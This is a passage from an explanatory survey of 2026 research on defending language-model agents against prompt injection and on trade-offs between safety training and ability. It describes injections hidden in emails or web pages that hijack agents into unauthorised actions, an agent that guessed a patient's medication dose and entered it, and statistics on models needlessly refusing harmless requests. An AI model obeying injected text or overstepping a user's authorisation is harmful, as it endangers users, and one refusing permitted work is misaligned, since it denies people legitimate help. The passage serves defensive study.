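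These are worst cases, and a developer can avoid many of them by choosing a design that is easy to check. An agent with a few simple tools and no interpreter is easier to certify, but it can't write and run its own programs. The sandbox lets the agent keep that ability when the danger is a single operation that the computer can block. It doesn't help when the danger comes from the program as a whole and every individual step is allowed.

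## Do language-model agents lose ability when they are made robust?

To resist prompt injection, an agent must ignore instructions that outsiders hide in emails or web pages but still use the other information there. In 2026, Chen and colleagues trained a model that did this fairly reliably and performed about as well as the undefended model on ordinary tasks. Some other defences, and some ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, reduce performance much more.

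### What trust labels make possible

SecPO, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains an agent to approximate a hypothetical ideal model, which responds to an input containing an injection the way the undefended model responds to the same input without it. The ideal model's answers are easy to obtain during training because the developers insert the injections themselves and can run the undefended model on each original input.

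In the earlier examples of conflict, the adversary made two situations that need different responses look identical. An attacker who can only write in untrusted material can't do this to the user's request. Software labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and the attacker can't change the labels. If "Forward the invoice to Ana" comes from the user, the agent should obey it, but if the same sentence comes from a web page, it should not. The labels differ even though the words are the same, so one agent can respond correctly to both. (The adviser in the theorem about public advice had no such way to tell its two users apart.)

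The labels, however, mark a whole email as untrusted, not just the injected sentence. Suppose the user asks how many customers want a refund, and one email contains the sentence "Please refund my order." The agent should count this customer without issuing a refund. But if an attacker inserted the sentence, the ideal model would leave the customer out, as if the sentence weren't there. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so it can't always match the ideal. Chen and colleagues treat ignoring injected text and reading it as data as separate goals, and they train for the first. An agent that read injected text as data, without ignoring it, would still be safe from hijacking, although false information could mislead it.

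### How SecPO differs from ordinary preference training

The best earlier defence of this kind, Meta-SecAlign, uses a standard training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of an input with an injection, x_inj, and two answers. The preferred answer, y₁, carries out the user's request, and the rejected answer, y₂, carries out the injected one. DPO and SecPO both minimise the average of

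−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁ | x_inj) / π(y₂ | x_inj) ) − log( q(y₁) / q(y₂) ) ] )

Here π gives the probabilities of the model being trained, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two methods differ only in q, the undefended model's probabilities, which DPO computes on the input with the injection and SecPO computes on the clean input.

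The loss is low when the model in training prefers the right answer much more strongly than the undefended model does. DPO measures the undefended model's preference with the injection present, when it has often already been fooled, so a modest improvement is enough for a low loss. SecPO measures that preference without the injection. For example, suppose the undefended model is 1,000 times as likely to give the hijacked answer as the right one when the injection is present, and 1,000 times as likely to give the right one when it is absent. Suppose also that training has already made the right answer 1,000 times as likely as the hijacked one despite the injection. An example's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(…), which is now 0.20 for DPO and 0.50 for SecPO, so this example has 2.5 times as much effect under SecPO. SecPO adds the most weight to examples in which the injection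 most changes the undefended model's preference.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO keeping the model close to an insecure original. Their proof assumes that preferences are partly random, but in the training data the right answer is always preferred. There, both losses keep falling toward zero as the right answer becomes more likely, so they have the same ultimate target. SecPO changes how strongly each example counts during the researchers' single pass through the data.

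The second change is adversarial training. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple, fixed injections. Chen and colleagues instead generated 240 injections for each training example and trained on the most effective one, much as adversarial training for images uses the most damaging perturbation found. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. They then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large.

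### Security without a measurable loss

Attackers with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 81.3% of 80 AgentDojo cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and 8.8% against SecPO. The table gives scores on nine tests of ability.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
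| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 96.1% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| SEP (following instructions) | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (agent tasks) | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DTaP (agent tasks, under attack) | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

SecPO's largest drop is 0.9 percentage points, on GSM8K. The DTaP score is a weaker measure of ability than the others because it also depends on how well the model resists attacks. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so it could fail to detect a drop of a few points.

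Adversarial training doesn't seem to have reduced ability in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although it usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers. When they added stronger injections to DPO, attack success on SEP fell from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the average score on the first six tests stayed level (88.4% and 88.5%). Switching to the SecPO loss reduced attack success further, to 13.3%, and the average score was 89.1%.

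Attackers still hijacked the SecPO model in 7 of the 80 AgentDojo cases and in 140 of 1,838 DTaP cases. In 75 of the 140, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack. Many of the successful injections presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat the model. They also point out that an attacker could plant a false bug report instead of an instruction, and people can fall for that too.

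These results are for a model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A related method, SecOPD, used the same injections to train Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on. The model's AgentDojo utility was 92.8% both before and after training, but 15.5% of DTaP attacks succeeded, compared with 7.6% for SecPO.

The method also assumes that the agent knows which text to trust and never needs to follow instructions in untrusted text. Some legitimate tasks break the second assumption. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on its website, the agent has to follow those steps but not an extra one that uploads the user's passwords. It must work out what the user's request authorises, which Chen and colleagues consider an open problem.

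In many tasks, the agent needs only facts from untrusted material, not instructions. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy another pair of running shoes for at most $100. The SecPO agent found a rating of 3.2 on the website, so it followed the user's instruction and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49.

### Other ways to train for robustness

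The method in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes much less of the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign. A language model's many attention heads set how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next word. The method gives each head a few adjustable gates that can reduce its attention to untrusted text. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction, a gate that multiplies the instruction's share by 0.1 leaves 91% of the attention on the request and 9% on the instruction. Other heads can still draw information from the untrusted text.

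When the researchers trained attackers to defeat these models, the most successful attacker hijacked the undefended Llama model in 99% of cases, Meta-SecAlign in 82% and the gated model in 1%. The effects on ability were mixed:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| WASP (web tasks) | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
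| MMLU-Pro, no worked examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The gates nearly halved the score on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans based on what they read. Robustness doesn't seem to require this loss. Meta-SecAlign scored higher than the undefended model on AgentDyn and reduced the success of fixed attacks from 18.5% to 5.4%, though the gates reduced it to 1.4%. On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the two defences offered similar combinations of security and utility on AgentDyn.

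Meta-SecAlign fell to 16.1% on MMLU-Pro with worked examples in the prompt but scored 68.6% without them, so this fall is also not a loss of knowledge. The model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this from training data with only one request per conversation. The method doesn't always cause this failure, since a Meta-SecAlign model with a different base model lost less than one point on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples in tests by Chen and colleagues.

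In a third approach, the agent learns from its own mistakes. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to injections and recorded what they did. They then used a stronger model to generate explanations of why the correct action was better, and trained the agents on these explanations and the correct actions. On AgentDojo, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, the Llama agent completed 36 of the 97 tasks, up from 27, and the Qwen agent completed 50, down from 59.

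The results may be opposite because the models started with different levels of ability. The training data contained thousands of demonstrations of how to use software tools, which probably helped the weaker Llama agent more. If so, its gain of nine tasks could hide a loss caused by the defence itself. Training another agent on the same demonstrations without injections would show whether it does.

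### What defences built around the model cost

Developers can surround a model with ordinary code that blocks unauthorised actions, instead of training the model to resist injections. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five such systems on AgentDojo, each with the same 15 open-weight models. Thirteen of them are small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

In CaMeL, the model writes a program to carry out the user's request, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In Progent, the model writes a policy listing what it may do. In IPIGuard, the model plans its tool calls before reading any outside material, and in DRIFT, the model writes a planned sequence of actions and a checklist. In all four systems, code then enforces what the model wrote.

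CapLite, the researchers' own system, requires the model to commit to every action that changes something, such as a payment or an email, before it reads any untrusted text. Code that doesn't rely on rules written by the model then allows the action only if details such as the recipient and the amount appear in the user's request. If a necessary detail appears only in outside material, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

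| System | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so their number roughly measures how much computing a system uses. The systems that let through fewer attacks generally completed fewer tasks. CaMeL and CapLite stopped nearly every attack, but their benign utility was less than half that of the undefended agent.

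Much of this loss occurs because the models are weak. With one model, CaMeL failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of cases. With Gemma-4-12B, which rarely had this problem, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and let no attacks through, while the undefended agent completed 63.4% and let 357 through. Xu and colleagues found that in 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the model's plan left out a necessary action. In another 38%, the agent carried out all its planned actions, or answered a question that required none, but still got the task wrong.

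The restrictions also reduce utility. When Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's check on recipients, amounts and similar details, benign utility rose by 5.6 points on eight of the models, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they instead let the model add actions after reading outside material, benign utility rose by 2.1 points and 53 attacks succeeded. Requests for confirmation count as failures in this test because nobody answers them. Of the 1,455 attack-free tasks, 84 ended with such a request, and the undefended agent completed 41 of those 84. The requests therefore explain about 3 points of the 31-point difference in benign utility.

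SecPO shows that a capable model can resist the same type of fixed attack without a similar loss of ability. On AgentDojo, none of these attacks succeeded against the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B, which had a benign utility of 90.7%. But attackers who adapted to that model still succeeded in some cases. CapLite guarantees that, whatever instructions the model follows, it cannot send money to an account that the user neither named nor confirmed. The guarantee doesn't cover the text of a message or the final answer to the user, so an injection could still change those.

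An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the 15 models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack.

### Agents that act too quickly

An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine but doesn't say by how much. One model guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record.

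Two other models scored each agent's behaviour from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Typical scores were:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 3 | 0 |
| Completes it directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then takes a safe action | 3 | 3 |

Plaut used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples chosen for safety, for helpfulness, for each in turn, or for both at once. Across the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Even the models trained for both goals at once fell on this line.

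Some models already come close to the behaviour in the last row of the table, which achieves both goals, so the pattern doesn't show that an agent must choose between them. One of the scoring models gave GPT-5.1 an average of 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. Phi 4, one of the four models Plaut trained, averaged 1.74 and 2.69 before training, so GPT-5.1 was far safer and almost as helpful. The training examples included GPT-5.1's behaviour, and safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated in those examples (R² = 0.01), but training on them didn't produce the same combination of safety and helpfulness.

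Plaut offers several possible reasons, including a weakness of DPO and the smaller number of examples for training both goals together. The scoring may also contribute, because Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness. Before safety training, the model guessed the dose and scored 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it sensibly asked the user for the dose but scored only 2. Part of the measured loss of helpfulness therefore comes from the model no longer taking actions that no careful user would want.

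The order of training also mattered. When Plaut trained for safety first and helpfulness second, the models kept an average of 84% of the safety gain. In the reverse order, they kept at most 11% of the helpfulness gain on average. These results cover one training method on small models and don't explain why safety lasted better.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at mathematics or science. A 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues named this loss the "safety tax" in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Training on short, direct refusals raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average score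 on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

They suspected that the training text was too unlike what the model itself would write, because other models or people had written it. So they asked the model to rephrase each training example in its own words, then trained it on the rephrased versions. The table shows the results for three sets of safety examples.

| Training examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rephrased | Safety, original wording | Safety, rephrased |
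|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, rephrasing doubled the reasoning score at the same level of safety, so at least half of that loss was avoidable. The best rephrased version still scored 9 points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests the model could already recognise harmful requests.

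Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reduce the tax by changing the training steps. At each step, their method calculates one direction of change that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, it replaces s with

s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) · r

This removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. For example, in a model with two parameters, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety step is (0, 2), which keeps the change to the second parameter and drops the harmful change to the first. If s and r pointed in exactly opposite directions, the correction would remove the whole safety step, but this is unlikely in a model with billions of parameters. The protection is exact only for very small steps and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

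A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters averaged 65.5% on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before training and 64.8% after it, though its score on one coding test fell by 6 points. Its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. For versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the average ability score rose slightly. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only one general test, MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

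The loss in reasoning ability also depends on the model and the training settings. In this study, the reasoning score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 examples fell by 4 points, compared with 17 points in the study by Xie and colleagues.

### Able but unwilling

A model that keeps its reasoning ability may still refuse requests it should answer. Sun and colleagues tested this with harmless requests, many of which look like harmful ones. The table shows how often versions of the 7-billion-parameter model refused them. The safety score here is the average of two tests.

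| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², without extra harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with extra harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.0% |

The reasoning score of 64.8% appears to belong to the version without the extra examples, because its safety scores match those in the main results exactly. That version kept nearly all its ability on reasoning tests but refused almost half of the harmless requests. Adding the extra examples, which reward the model for recognising and answering harmless requests, halved needless refusals but lowered safety by 3 points.

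An agent can refuse most harmful requests while refusing few harmless ones. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. GPT-5 refused 77.9% of the harmful tasks and 8.3% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, did worse on both measures, refusing 16.0% of the harmful tasks and 19.0% of the harmless ones. Because there were only 60 harmless tasks, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 5%.

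When Ma and colleagues told the agents which tool to use at each step, Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks and still none of the harmless ones. GPT-5-Mini refused a similar share of the harmful tasks (95.2%), but its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 10% to 35%.

The test can also count inability as caution. Some agents, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, seemed to refuse the most complex harmful tasks more often than the simplest ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to agents failing the tasks in ways the test counts as refusals. If they are right, a more capable agent that was equally willing to attempt harmful tasks would look less safe.

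Needless refusals also affect agents designed to resist prompt injection. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They also found that excessive refusals contributed substantially to Opus 5.0's lower score. Without results for a version of Opus 5.0 that lacks defences against prompt injection, we can't tell how much of the 13-point difference those defences caused.
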